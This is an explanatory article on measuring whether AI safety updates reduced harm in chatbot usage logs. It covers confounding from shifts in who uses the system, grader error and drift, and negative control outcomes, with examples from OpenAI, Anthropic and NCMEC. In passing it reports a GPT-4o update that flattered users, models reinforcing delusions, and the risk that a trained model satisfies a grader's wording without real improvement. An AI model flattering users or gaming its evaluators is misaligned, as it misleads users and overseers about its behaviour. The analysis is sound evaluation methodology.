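# Negative control outcomes for judging whether a safety change reduced harm in AI usage logs

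## What a before-and-after comparison of usage logs measures

Companies that run AI chatbots keep usage logs, which are records of real conversations. An automated grader usually labels these conversations, for instance by marking harmful responses. When a company retrains its model, installs a filter or rewrites a product rule to make the system safer, it can compare the rate of harmful responses in the logs before and after the change. This comparison measures the effect of the safety change combined with the effects of anything else that changed between the two periods, such as who was using the system or how the company recorded harm. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they compare patients who took a drug with patients who did not. One of their checks is a negative control outcome, which is a recorded quantity that the treatment could not have affected but that hidden differences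 between the groups would affect.

### OpenAI's estimate of October 2025

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported a 65% to 80% fall in responses that did not fully comply with the company's desired behaviour. The figure is for production traffic, meaning real users' conversations with the live system. The company credited an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. More than 170 clinicians had helped prepare the update. OpenAI compared the updated model with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the updated version to 3 October.

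| Domain | Estimated fall in production | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall found by clinicians, against GPT-4o | Automated test: compliant responses, old and new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 0.15% | 0.05% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 0.15% | 0.03% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

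The conversations at issue are a tiny share of traffic but involve many people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* multiplied the shares by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users to estimate that about 560,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million are in each of the other two groups, with some people in more than one group.

The clinicians' results and the automated tests are separate evidence from the production estimate. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 responses and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, but the baseline was GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had already reported that the original GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o by more than 25% in handling mental health emergencies, so some of the improvement the clinicians saw probably predates the October update.

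The automated tests do compare the August and October versions. OpenAI ran both on the same set of more than 1,000 conversations in each domain, which it had picked because models tend to fail on them. Because the conversations were the same, a change in ChatGPT's users cannot explain the gain. But the gain in ordinary traffic is likely to differ, and OpenAI cautions that error rates on these tests do not represent that traffic. Failures on the mental health test fell by roughly 90%, compared with an estimated 65% in production.

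OpenAI also warned that its production estimates of how common these conversations are "may change materially" as it refines its definitions and methods and as its users' behaviour changes. Because the events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the published number a lot. The company added that future measurements might not be directly comparable to past ones.

### From conversations to a rate

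OpenAI did not describe in detail how it produced the October figures, but some of its researchers later published an account of similar work. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the slower "Thinking" versions of four successive GPT-5 models. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. A grader, which was another language model following written instructions, then judged whether the last response in each conversation fell into any of 20 categories of misbehaviour. The rate is the number of flagged responses divided by the number of responses sampled.

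These rates are low enough that chance can noticeably change them. For GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues recorded unsafe self-harm responses at 5 per 100,000 in a sample of about 200,000 conversations. That is about ten responses, and chance alone can easily move a count of ten by three or four. The grader also makes mistakes, and OpenAI acknowledged in October that it had to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases.

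The denominator matters as much as the count. Williams and colleagues divided by all sampled responses, so their self-harm rate can fall just because fewer people bring up the subject. OpenAI's 65% figure for mental health refers to responses within "challenging conversations" on that topic. This avoids errors from changes in how often people raise the topic, but the challenging conversations themselves may become easier or harder from one month to the next. Readers outside the company can rarely check this because, as Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, outside evaluators generally have no access to the conversations.

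### The comparison nobody can observe

If someone in distress writes to ChatGPT in late October and the updated model answers badly, the log can't show whether the August model would have answered badly too, because only the updated model replied. Transluce, a research group that tests AI systems, can test dozens of models with the same simulated user. It describes this kind of controlled comparison as impossible with real traffic, where no two users have the same conversation.

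Statisticians give every conversation two potential outcomes. Y1 is the harm that occurs if the safety change is in place, and Y0 is the harm that occurs if it is not. A is 0 for a record from before the change and 1 for a record from after it. The logged harm outcome, Y, is then Y0 in the before period and Y1 in the after period. The other potential outcome in each period is counterfactual, meaning it is the harm that would have occurred under the condition that was not in place.

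Average effects are easier to estimate than effects on single cases. The average effect in the after period is the harm rate observed after the change minus the rate that the same traffic would have had without it. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls this the average causal effect on the treated units. The logs contain the first rate but not the second, which is the average of Y0 in the after period. A before-and-after comparison substitutes the average of Y0 in the before period.

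That substitution works only if the two averages are equal. Confounding makes them unequal when something differs between the periods that would have changed the harm rate even without the safety change. If the logs record the difference, an analyst can adjust for it. *Principles of confounder selection* gives the condition for this adjustment, which is that among records with the same measured characteristics, the potential outcomes are independent of which treatment a record received. A difference that the logs do not record, such as the share of users at high risk, is an unmeasured confounder, U.

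The size of the resulting error follows from a few lines of algebra. Let E[Y | A = 1] stand for the average of Y over records from the after period. The before-and-after difference is

E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0].

Since the after logs contain Y1 and the before logs contain Y0, this equals

E[Y1 | A = 1] − E[Y0 | A = 0].

Now subtract the missing average, E[Y0 | A = 1], and add it back:

(E[Y1 | A = 1] − E[Y0 | A = 1]) + (E[Y0 | A = 1] − E[Y0 | A = 0]).

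The first bracket is the effect in the after period. The second is the bias. In words:

**before-and-after difference = effect in the after period + (untreated harm rate after − untreated harm rate before)**

The identity holds regardless of what the users are like or how the model works, provided the label in the log records the harm in the same way in both periods. A new version of the grader could change how it labels the harm.

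Economists use the same decomposition. *Treatment effects at the margin* (2025) applies it to a reform that changed which firms chose to hire. It splits the difference between employers before and after the reform into an effect on the later group and a change in untreated outcomes caused by the group's new composition. Similarly, a stricter chatbot may drive some high-risk users to a competitor. Harm in the logs then falls, and the decomposition counts that fall as bias even though the safety change caused it. This seems right, since the people who left may be experiencing the same harm elsewhere.

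Bias can also make a change look worse than it was. Williams and colleagues recorded responses that encouraged emotional reliance at a rate of 12.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 32.1 for GPT-5.4. The newer model may have behaved worse, or it may have been used in different conversations, and the two rates alone don't show which explanation is right.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A chatbot's sensitive conversations come from two types of user, high-risk and low-risk, and the logs do not record each user's type. Without the safety change, harm occurs in 36% of high-risk users' conversations and 4% of low-risk users' conversations. High-risk users account for half of sensitive conversations before the change and a quarter after it, for reasons unrelated to the change.

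Before the change, the harm rate is half of 36% plus half of 4%, or 20%. If the company had done nothing, the after-period rate would have been a quarter of 36% plus three-quarters of 4%, or 12%. With the change, the company observes a rate of 9%.

| | Before | After, had there been no change | After, as observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk share of conversations (hidden) | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Harm rate | 20% | 12% (hidden) | 9% |
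| Rate of control W | 30% | 20% | 20% |

The harm rate fell by 11 percentage points, from 20% to 9%. The shift in users accounted for 8 of those points, and the safety change accounted for the other 3, from 12% to 9%. Companies tend to announce relative reductions, and the before-and-after comparison also overstates the effect in those terms. The drop from 20% to 9% is a 55% reduction, while the true effect of the safety change is a 25% reduction. Relative changes multiply, so the harm rate ended at 0.45 of its old level, which is 0.60 for the shift in users times 0.75 for the safety change.

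The difficulty arises only because the log doesn't record each user's type. If it did, an analyst could measure the safety change's effect within each group. For example, if the change removed a quarter of the harm in both groups, the rate would fall from 36% to 27% among high-risk users and from 4% to 3% among low-risk users. These are falls of 9 points and 1 point. Weighting them by the after-period mix of one high-risk user to three low-risk users gives the correct answer, a fall of 3 points.

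If the high-risk share instead rises from a quarter to a half, the same safety change appears to increase harm. The harm rate would have risen from 12% to 20% without the change but rises only to 15% with it, so the company sees a 3-point increase even though the change prevented a further 5-point rise.

This kind of accounting works with percentage points or ratios of rates, but not with odds ratios. In *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited*, Greenland and Robins recount an older argument that adjusting for another variable can change an odds ratio even when there is no confounding.

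The last row of the table shows W, a negative control outcome, say whether the conversation began after midnight. W occurs in 50% of high-risk conversations and 10% of low-risk ones, and within each type it is unrelated to harm or to the period. The safety change cannot affect W, but its rate still drops from 30% to 20% because there are fewer high-risk users. The analyst has the before and after rates for harm (20% and 9%) and for W (30% and 20%), and wants to find the hidden 12%.

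### What OpenAI's description leaves open

The invented example is not evidence about ChatGPT, and the 65% to 80% may be accurate. There is good reason to think the update improved the model, because the newer version of GPT-5 did far better than the older one on the same automated tests in all three domains. Independent work also found improvement over a longer span. Transluce reported in August 2026 that, in simulated conversations, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of cases, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other models of its generation. It is still uncertain how much of the fall seen in production traffic was caused by the update.

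It is unclear whether OpenAI made a before-and-after comparison, because the company gave no sample sizes, dates or study design for the production estimate. It may have run both versions side by side, or replayed old conversations through the new model, and either would change the verdict. OpenAI had been more explicit about its method two months earlier, when its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported early A/B tests of sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with users. Sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. In an A/B test, the company assigns users at random to the old or the new version over the same weeks. As Ding's textbook explains, random assignment balances the potential outcomes across the two groups, which brings the bias term to zero apart from chance.

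If the October figure did come from comparing periods, the published description does not rule out changes in who was having sensitive conversations, in how bad those conversations were, or in the grader. A week after the announcement, a team at Georgetown Law (2025) complained that OpenAI had not described in detail how it identified problematic exchanges, and asked for consistent criteria and measurements over time.

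Between the two versions, OpenAI twice changed which model answered distressed users, which complicates the comparison. On 2 September, OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, whichever model the user had picked. By 28 September it was testing the system, according to a statement from Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. On 3 October, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* that these conversations would go to the updated default model instead, including those of users who had selected a different non-reasoning model. The default model thus probably answered a different pool of people in October than in August, so comparing only that model's logs would introduce a bias of unknown direction. Comparing all ChatGPT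 traffic would avoid this bias, but would count any benefit of the routing as an effect of the update.

It is also unclear what counts as the safety change. OpenAI attributed the mental health figure to the GPT-5 update, but for self-harm and suicide it cited "additional safeguards and the improved model" together. In the October announcement it also mentioned wider access to crisis hotlines without giving a date, so readers cannot tell whether the 65% includes the effect of that access. The combined effect may be the right thing to measure for someone who wants to know whether ChatGPT became safer, but someone deciding whether to retrain another model in the same way needs the effect of the retraining alone.

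Later announcements have not settled whether the harms have become less common. Platformer had hoped for updated data on this within a year. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported further gains, but the figures came from internal evaluations of difficult cases, not from production traffic.

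## How the mix of users and uses shifts between periods

A chatbot's traffic can change substantially in a few months, whether or not the company alters the model. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March 2026 report in a series on how people use Claude, compares conversations on the Claude.ai chatbot in November 2025 and February 2026. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes some of the fall in coursework to winter breaks and says a rise in sign-ups from around February brought in more casual users.

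Because these figures are shares of a total, a fall in one pushes up the others. If coursework had shrunk and all other conversations had kept their November proportions, personal use would have risen to about 38%, accounting for three of the seven points. A harm rate per conversation behaves the same way. If students go on holiday while the same number of people write to a chatbot about suicide, the number of harmful responses may not change, but the rate rises because there are fewer conversations in total.

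AI usage changes a lot with the school year. OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026) reports that US messages about classwork and homework peak at more than 460 million a week in term time and stay above 180 million a week in summer. If a company updated its model in June and compared May with July, the two months would contain quite different sets of conversations.

Traffic also changes within a week and around particular dates. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic put personal use at around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. At weekends people ask less often for slide decks and marketing copy, and more often for emotional support or answers to medical questions. Many of the harms at issue occur in these last two kinds of conversation. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

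An analyst can account for the weekly cycle by comparing whole weeks, but a new model may not stay in use that long. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on Friday 25 April 2025 and had decided by that Sunday to withdraw because it flattered users too much. Its first two full days of logs covered a weekend.

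### New users and changed habits

If a shift in usage between periods comes from new users, an analyst can remove most of it by keeping only accounts that were active in both periods. This doesn't work if the shift comes from existing users changing their habits.

New users seem to explain most of the change in how people used Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found that simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks in the first ten days of that period to 49.2% in the last ten. They also followed about 12,000 users from what was probably their first conversation, and found that their habits barely changed. Changes across the population were about three times as large as changes within individuals, mainly because people who joined later used Copilot differently from the start.

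In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of all use over roughly a year to mid-2025. More than two-thirds of the growth in these messages came from within sign-up cohorts (groups of people who joined at about the same time). Some members of a cohort stop using the product, so part of that growth could reflect who stayed. But a later paper with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), found a similar change within individual users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Conversations in which people mainly express themselves, rather than ask for information or delegate a task, grew to roughly a fifth of the total in each country.

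ChatGPT's users have changed as well. Among users whose names OpenAI could classify, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* reports that users over 35 sent a growing share of messages in the first quarter of 2026.

In Anthropic's February data, the newest Claude users devoted 44% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier. It is hard to tell from a single snapshot whether people turn to work as they gain experience or the early adopters were more work-minded all along. Anthropic also notes that it does not observe people who signed up a year ago and have since left.

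Keeping only accounts that were active in both periods leaves out everyone who left in between, and the remaining accounts are older in the after period. Usage changes as accounts age. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day than they did at the start and have tried twice as many kinds of task.

### Adjusting for the recorded mix

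When the logs record a characteristic that has shifted, such as the purpose of each conversation, the analyst can stratify by it. This means comparing the two periods' harm rates within each category, then averaging the rates across categories with the same weights for both periods.

This example uses Anthropic's figures for the share of personal use, but the harm rates are invented. In it, the safety change halves harm in personal conversations and has no effect on other conversations.

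| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Personal share of conversations | 35% | 42% |
| Harm per 100,000 personal conversations | 40 | 20 |
| Harm per 100,000 other conversations | 10 | 10 |
| Harm per 100,000 conversations overall | 20.5 | 14.2 |

The unadjusted comparison gives a fall of 6.3 per 100,000, or 31%. This understates the benefit because personal conversations, which carry more risk, became more common.

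One way to adjust is to reweight the after-period traffic to the before-period mix. Each personal conversation in the after period gets a weight of 35/42, and each other conversation gets a weight of 65/58. The after-period rate becomes 35% of 20 plus 65% of 10, or 13.5 per 100,000, which is 7.0 (34%) lower than the before-period rate. This is the effect the change would have had on the before-period traffic.

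The effect in the after period requires the opposite calculation, which reweights the before-period traffic to the after-period mix. If X is the recorded category, the estimate of the missing untreated rate is

E[Y0 | A = 1] = Σₓ P(X = x | A = 1) × E[Y | A = 0, X = x].

The analyst multiplies each category's harm rate before the change by its share of traffic after the change, then adds the results. Here that gives 42% of 40 plus 58% of 10, or 22.6 per 100,000. The observed rate is 14.2, so the safety change lowered harm by 8.4 per 100,000, or 37%. The two adjusted figures differ because the change reduces harm only in personal conversations, which make up a larger share of traffic in the after period. Both figures are correct, but a company should say which one it is reporting.

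Reweighting works only if every category that receives weight appears in the other period's logs. Tasks often meet this condition. Anthropic found that almost all the tasks in its February sample had appeared in at least one earlier sample. Serious harms are harder to handle because they are rare. Splitting ten harmful responses among twenty categories leaves many categories with none, and the reweighted rate can then depend heavily on one or two cases. Broad categories avoid this, but they can hide large differences between the conversations within them.

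### When severity is not recorded

The formula for the missing rate assumes that the untreated harm rate within each category would have been the same in both periods. If it would not have been, the bias that remains is the average, over the after-period mix, of the change in untreated harm within each category:

Σₓ P(X = x | A = 1) × (E[Y0 | A = 1, X = x] − E[Y0 | A = 0, X = x]).

Differences in how distressed users are can easily cause this. A log may label two conversations "personal" or even "emotional support" when one person has had a bad day at work and the other is planning to end their life. As in the earlier example of high-risk and low-risk users, the people most likely to be harmed can become less common without any change in the recorded categories.

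Suppose that in the table above, 2% of personal conversations before the change came from people in severe distress. Their harm rate was 1,510 per 100,000, and the rate for all other personal conversations was 10, which together give the 40 per 100,000 in the table. Now suppose the severely distressed share falls to 1% in the after period, for reasons unrelated to the safety change. The untreated rate for personal conversations would then have dropped to 25. The missing overall rate is 42% of 25 plus 58% of 10, which is 16.3, and the true effect is a fall of 2.1 per 100,000. The analyst who adjusted for purpose reported a fall of 8.4, which is four times the true effect. The unadjusted fall of 6.3 was closer to the truth, because the growth in personal use had partly offset the decline in severe distress and the analyst corrected only for the growth.

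Adding more recorded variables helps if they capture the severity, but it is hard to know when they do. Anthropic had a similar problem when it asked whether experienced users get better results from Claude. Experienced users' success rate was about 5 percentage points higher than newer users'. The gap shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow tasks, and widened to about 4 when it also accounted for the model, the type of use and the country. Anthropic concluded that simple differences in tasks don't explain the gap, but it could not rule out that early adopters were more technically skilled.

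A company could also use an automated grader to score the severity of each conversation. The score would have to be based only on what the user wrote before the model replied, because a bad response can make someone more distressed, and a refusal to engage may lead them to stop describing how they feel. A score based on the whole conversation partly measures the effect of the safety change, and adjusting for it can remove some of the effect the analyst wants to find.

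### When the safety change itself alters the mix

Traffic can shift suddenly for reasons unrelated to the safety change. On 28 February 2026, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in one day after OpenAI made a deal with the US Department of War, according to Sensor Tower (2026), a firm that tracks app use. Anthropic had declined to work with the Pentagon, and downloads of its Claude app surged. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) puts Claude's share of the US chatbot app market at 1.5% in January and 13.1% in April, while ChatGPT's share fell from 45.3% to 38.1%. If either company had released a safety update that March, its logs from before and after would have covered noticeably different groups of people. An analyst should try to remove the effect of a shift like this, because it would have happened without the safety update.

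A safety change can also cause people to leave, as when a stricter model drives distressed users to a competitor. Whether to adjust for their departure depends on what the analyst wants to know.

Analysts who want to know whether the new model gives better answers should adjust for the change in users and uses, because otherwise the loss of some conversations would count as an improvement in the answers. If they want to know whether the company's users are better off, they should not adjust away the departures, and they also need to find out what happened to the people who left. They can't learn this from the effect in the after period, which covers only the remaining traffic.

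Sometimes removing users is the purpose of the change. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that in October 2025 Character.AI, which lets people chat with fictional characters, said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with them. If the ban works, later logs of open-ended chats will contain no minors, so analysts cannot reweight them to match the earlier mix of ages. A lower harm rate in those chats would not show that the characters had become safer for adults. Nor would it show whether the teenagers are now safer or have moved to a service with weaker safeguards.

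### Harm per conversation and harm per person

Companies usually report harm per conversation or per response. Harm per person is the number of harmful responses divided by the number of people in a fixed group, such as everyone who used the system in the month before the change, including those who have since left. Measuring harm per person can lead to a different conclusion about whether the change reduced harm.

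A hypothetical chatbot has 1,000 users who each have ten conversations a month. A hundred of these users are in distress, and 30% of their conversations are harmful, compared with 1% for the other 900. That makes 300 harmful conversations among distressed users and 90 among the rest, or 390 out of 10,000, a rate of 3.9%.

The company then makes its model stricter. The answers are no better on average, but half of the distressed users dislike the new tone and leave. The logs now contain 240 harmful conversations out of 9,500, a rate of about 2.5%, and the company can announce a 35% reduction in harm per conversation. What happened to the original 1,000 people depends on where the 50 leavers went:

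- If they have as many conversations with a rival that is no better or worse, the group still has 390 harmful conversations a month, and harm per person has not changed.
- If the rival handles 40% of their conversations badly, the total rises to 440.
- If they stop using chatbots and come to no harm elsewhere, it falls to 240, and the change really did protect them, though not by improving the answers.

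The company's logs are identical in all three cases. If the logs had recorded who was in distress, the analyst could have found that the rate within each group had not changed, and concluded that the answers had not improved. But reweighting could not show what happened to the people who left.

The two measures can diverge even if nobody leaves, because harm per person is harm per conversation times the number of conversations per person. Suppose a friendlier and safer model cuts the harm rate from 4% to 3% of conversations, and people like it enough to talk to it 50% more. Harm per conversation falls by a quarter, but harm per person rises by an eighth. People tend to use ChatGPT more the longer they have had it, so part of any increase in use would have happened anyway. An estimate of the safety change's effect should include only the increase that the change caused.

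### Evidence that users leave after a safety change

The best evidence that a model's manner affects whether people return comes from the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. Before the release, OpenAI A/B tested several candidate versions on some of its users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the version OpenAI went on to release and were more likely to return to it daily. Because users were assigned at random, differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result. This change made the model less safe, but the finding suggests that making a model less flattering could lead to fewer visits.

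Which visits a company loses also matters. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not establish that heavy use caused the harm. But if a safer model mainly deters heavy users, high-risk conversations will disappear from the logs at a disproportionate rate.

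This seems to have worried OpenAI. In October 2025, Nick Turley told employees that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. He also wrote that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. Platformer reported that Google's Gemini had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, while ChatGPT's usage had levelled off. In December, visits to ChatGPT's website fell by 5.59% while visits to Gemini's rose by 28.38% (Fortune, 2026). People may have left because ChatGPT had become colder or because Gemini had become better, and we can't separate the two explanations using these totals.

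Many users complained. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes paying users' anger when OpenAI began sending sensitive conversations to a more cautious model. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts on X from a campaign to keep GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed in August 2025, restored after protests and retired in February 2026. Wu draws on Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving) and voice (complaining) as responses to a product getting worse. The posts are evidence of voice, but they don't show how many people left, and someone campaigning to save a model may well still be using it.

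Few software developers seem to switch AI providers when they lose a model. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source applications whose AI model had been shut down or was about to be. Of 2,236 code changes that named a replacement, 8% moved to a different provider. This is some evidence against mass departures, but a developer replacing a model name in code is in a very different position from a person who has lost a confidant.

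However, even a small number of departures can distort a harm rate. By the time GPT-4o was retired, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Some of them objected to the guardrails in newer models. If all of them had left, ChatGPT's total traffic would hardly have changed. But the groups behind OpenAI's October figures were about as small, at 0.07% to 0.15% of weekly users. If the people who left came mostly from those groups, the measured harm could fall sharply.

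## How changes in logging and grading can look like a fall in harm

The recorded harm rate can fall even when the users and the model's answers stay the same, if the company changes how it records harm. To calculate the rate, a company decides which conversations to keep, which of those to sample, how to grade them, what counts as harm, and what to divide the count by. Changing any of these is a logging change and can move the rate.

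OpenAI's researchers left out temporary chats when they analysed ChatGPT's logs. If a news story about privacy led people in distress to switch to temporary chats, the recorded rate of distress would fall even though the same conversations were still taking place.

Sampling matters because companies often use a risk score to find rare harms instead of grading randomly chosen conversations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Sampling with a risk score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample, so Pinterest weights each item to offset its chance of selection. In simulations, a worse risk score widened the margin of error but did not bias the estimate. Without the weights,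 a new risk score could change the measured rate several times over.

A new definition can change a rate's numerator, its denominator or both. If a chatbot gives 100 bad responses in 1,000 "challenging" conversations, the rate is 10%. Suppose the company widens the category to include another 1,000 milder conversations, which contain 20 bad responses. The rate drops to 6%, although no response has changed.

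### A reporting change that removed millions of reports

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, runs the CyberTipline, where online platforms report suspected child sexual exploitation. Reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024 (NCMEC, 2025), partly because NCMEC had begun letting large platforms "bundle" related reports. A viral image shared by thousands of people could then produce a few reports instead of thousands.

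NCMEC's chief legal officer broke down the fall for a US House subcommittee in *Testimony of Yiota Souras* (2025). Only Meta used bundling, starting in March 2024. When NCMEC unbundled the reports, it counted 29.2 million incidents for 2024, so bundling accounts for 8.7 million of the 15.7 million fall, or 55%.

Platforms also reported 7 million fewer incidents. Souras thought the most likely cause was that Facebook Messenger had begun encrypting messages end to end by default, which limits what Meta can detect. Facebook's reports fell by about 6.9 million even after NCMEC adjusted for bundling and for a narrower definition of what Meta reported. The narrower definition removed at most 200,000 reports. Souras said the decline did not mean that there were fewer crimes. We can't tell from the counts alone whether crime rose or fell, and the part of the drop in reports due to bundling is clearly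 not evidence of either.

Reporting changes can also push counts up. In May 2024 a US law, the REPORT Act, began requiring platforms to report child sex trafficking and online enticement. NCMEC's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights* finds that trafficking referrals rose by about 260% from the first half of 2024 to the second, while enticement referrals fell by about 9%. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records increases in 2025 of 323% for trafficking and 158% for enticement, and says the law affected both.

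### How a grader's errors enter the rate

An automated grader makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of truly harmful responses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it leaves unflagged. The recorded rate combines the harm it catches with its false alarms:

**recorded rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)**

Suppose harm occurs in 20% of conversations in both periods and neither grader flags harmless conversations. The old grader detects 80% of harmful conversations (its sensitivity), so the recorded rate is 16%. If a new grader detects 60%, the recorded rate is 12%. Harm appears to have fallen by 25% although it has not changed. A difference this large is plausible, as Dobi and colleagues found a double-digit spread in sensitivity among the models they tested.

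An inaccurate grader distorts the measured change in harm much less if its accuracy stays constant. For example, a grader that misses 40% of harm in both periods but raises no false alarms still gives the correct percentage reduction.

An analyst who knows the grader's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

**true rate = (recorded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

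In the example, dividing 12% by 0.6 gives the true 20%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model graders and estimates the error rates from a sample that people have also labelled.

When harm is rare, most of the flagged responses can be false alarms. This example has a true rate of 1 in 10,000 and a sensitivity of 80%:

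| | True harm per 100,000 | Specificity | Recorded harm per 100,000 | Change in recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 99.9% | 108 | |
| Safety change halves harm, same grader | 5 | 99.9% | 104 | −4% |
| No effect on harm, new grader | 10 | 99.95% | 58 | −46% |

Only 8 of the 108 flags in the first row are real. Halving true harm therefore barely changes the total, while raising the grader's specificity by 0.05 percentage points nearly halves it. The new grader is more accurate than the old one, but the company would still be wrong to present the lower flag rate as a fall in harm.

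Graders for rare harms can be more specific than this. Williams and colleagues recorded unsafe self-harm responses at 5 per 100,000, so, apart from chance, their grader wrongly flagged at most about 5 in every 100,000 harmless responses. But if 3 of those 5 flags were false alarms and a new version of the grader raised only 1 false alarm, the recorded rate would fall by 40% with no change in harm.

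Dobi and colleagues report that most of Pinterest's false alarms are borderline content, so a rate inflated by them still tracks something that makes the site worse for users. They count these cases as errors, though, because the metric is supposed to follow the written policy.

### How graders drift

When a company replaces the model behind a grader, the change in scores is hard to predict. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three models scored the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma model was stricter on a small test set but not clearly different on a larger pool. The new Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score, though it wrote a specific rationale for each. These were quality scores, not harm labels, so the sizes of the shifts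 may not carry over. But the results are a reason not to assume that a newer grader is stricter and that a recorded fall in harm therefore understates the real one.

Li (2026) tested a way to tell a change in the grader from a change in the product in *Who Drifted*. The current grader regularly rescores a fixed set of items that people have labelled. Since neither the items nor the human labels change, a lasting shift in the scores must come from the grader. When Li switched the grader from one Gemini model to another, the method identified the cause in all 60 runs. When Li made the grading prompt stricter, it identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset. A common alternative, which repeats a standard significance test every time a new score arrives, raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

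Without known cases to check against, a change in measurement accuracy can look just like a change in the thing being measured. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) has this problem with detectors of AI-written text. Its statistical model assumes that a detector's sensitivity drifts equally across broad groups of pages, because separate drift in each small group would look the same as a change in the amount of AI text there.

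Even an unchanged grader can make different errors when it grades a new model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured this with sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3. Applying a single error correction to both models can make the comparison worse, and in one case it led to the wrong model being rated more accurate with high confidence.

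A safety change could easily cause this kind of shift. Suppose harm occurs in 20% of conversations, half of it blatant and half subtle, and the grader detects 95% of the blatant cases and 65% of the subtle ones. The recorded rate is then 16%. If the change removes all the blatant cases but no subtle ones, the true rate halves to 10%, but the recorded rate falls by 59%, to 6.5%.

Training may add to the problem because OpenAI uses the same written guides to desired behaviour for teaching its models and tracking their performance. A new model might therefore learn to satisfy a guide's wording with responses that a grader would accept but a clinician would not.

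### Which controls respond to a logging change

A negative control outcome can reveal a logging change only if that change also affects the control. *Negative Controls to Detect Selection Bias and Measurement Bias in Epidemiologic Studies* (Arnold, Ercumen and colleagues, 2016) explains how negative controls can detect confounding, as well as errors in who enters a study and how researchers measure outcomes.

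One example is a study of a cholera vaccine in rural Haiti. The researchers recruited patients at treatment centres and worried that differences in who came for treatment might bias the result, so they also ran a second study on patients whose diarrhoea had tested negative for cholera. The vaccine cannot prevent other kinds of diarrhoea, so any apparent protection against them would have been a sign of bias. The researchers estimated that the vaccine gave 58% protection against cholera, and found no association between vaccination and other diarrhoea. This control is useful because both groups of patients sought treatment for similar symptoms at the same centres.

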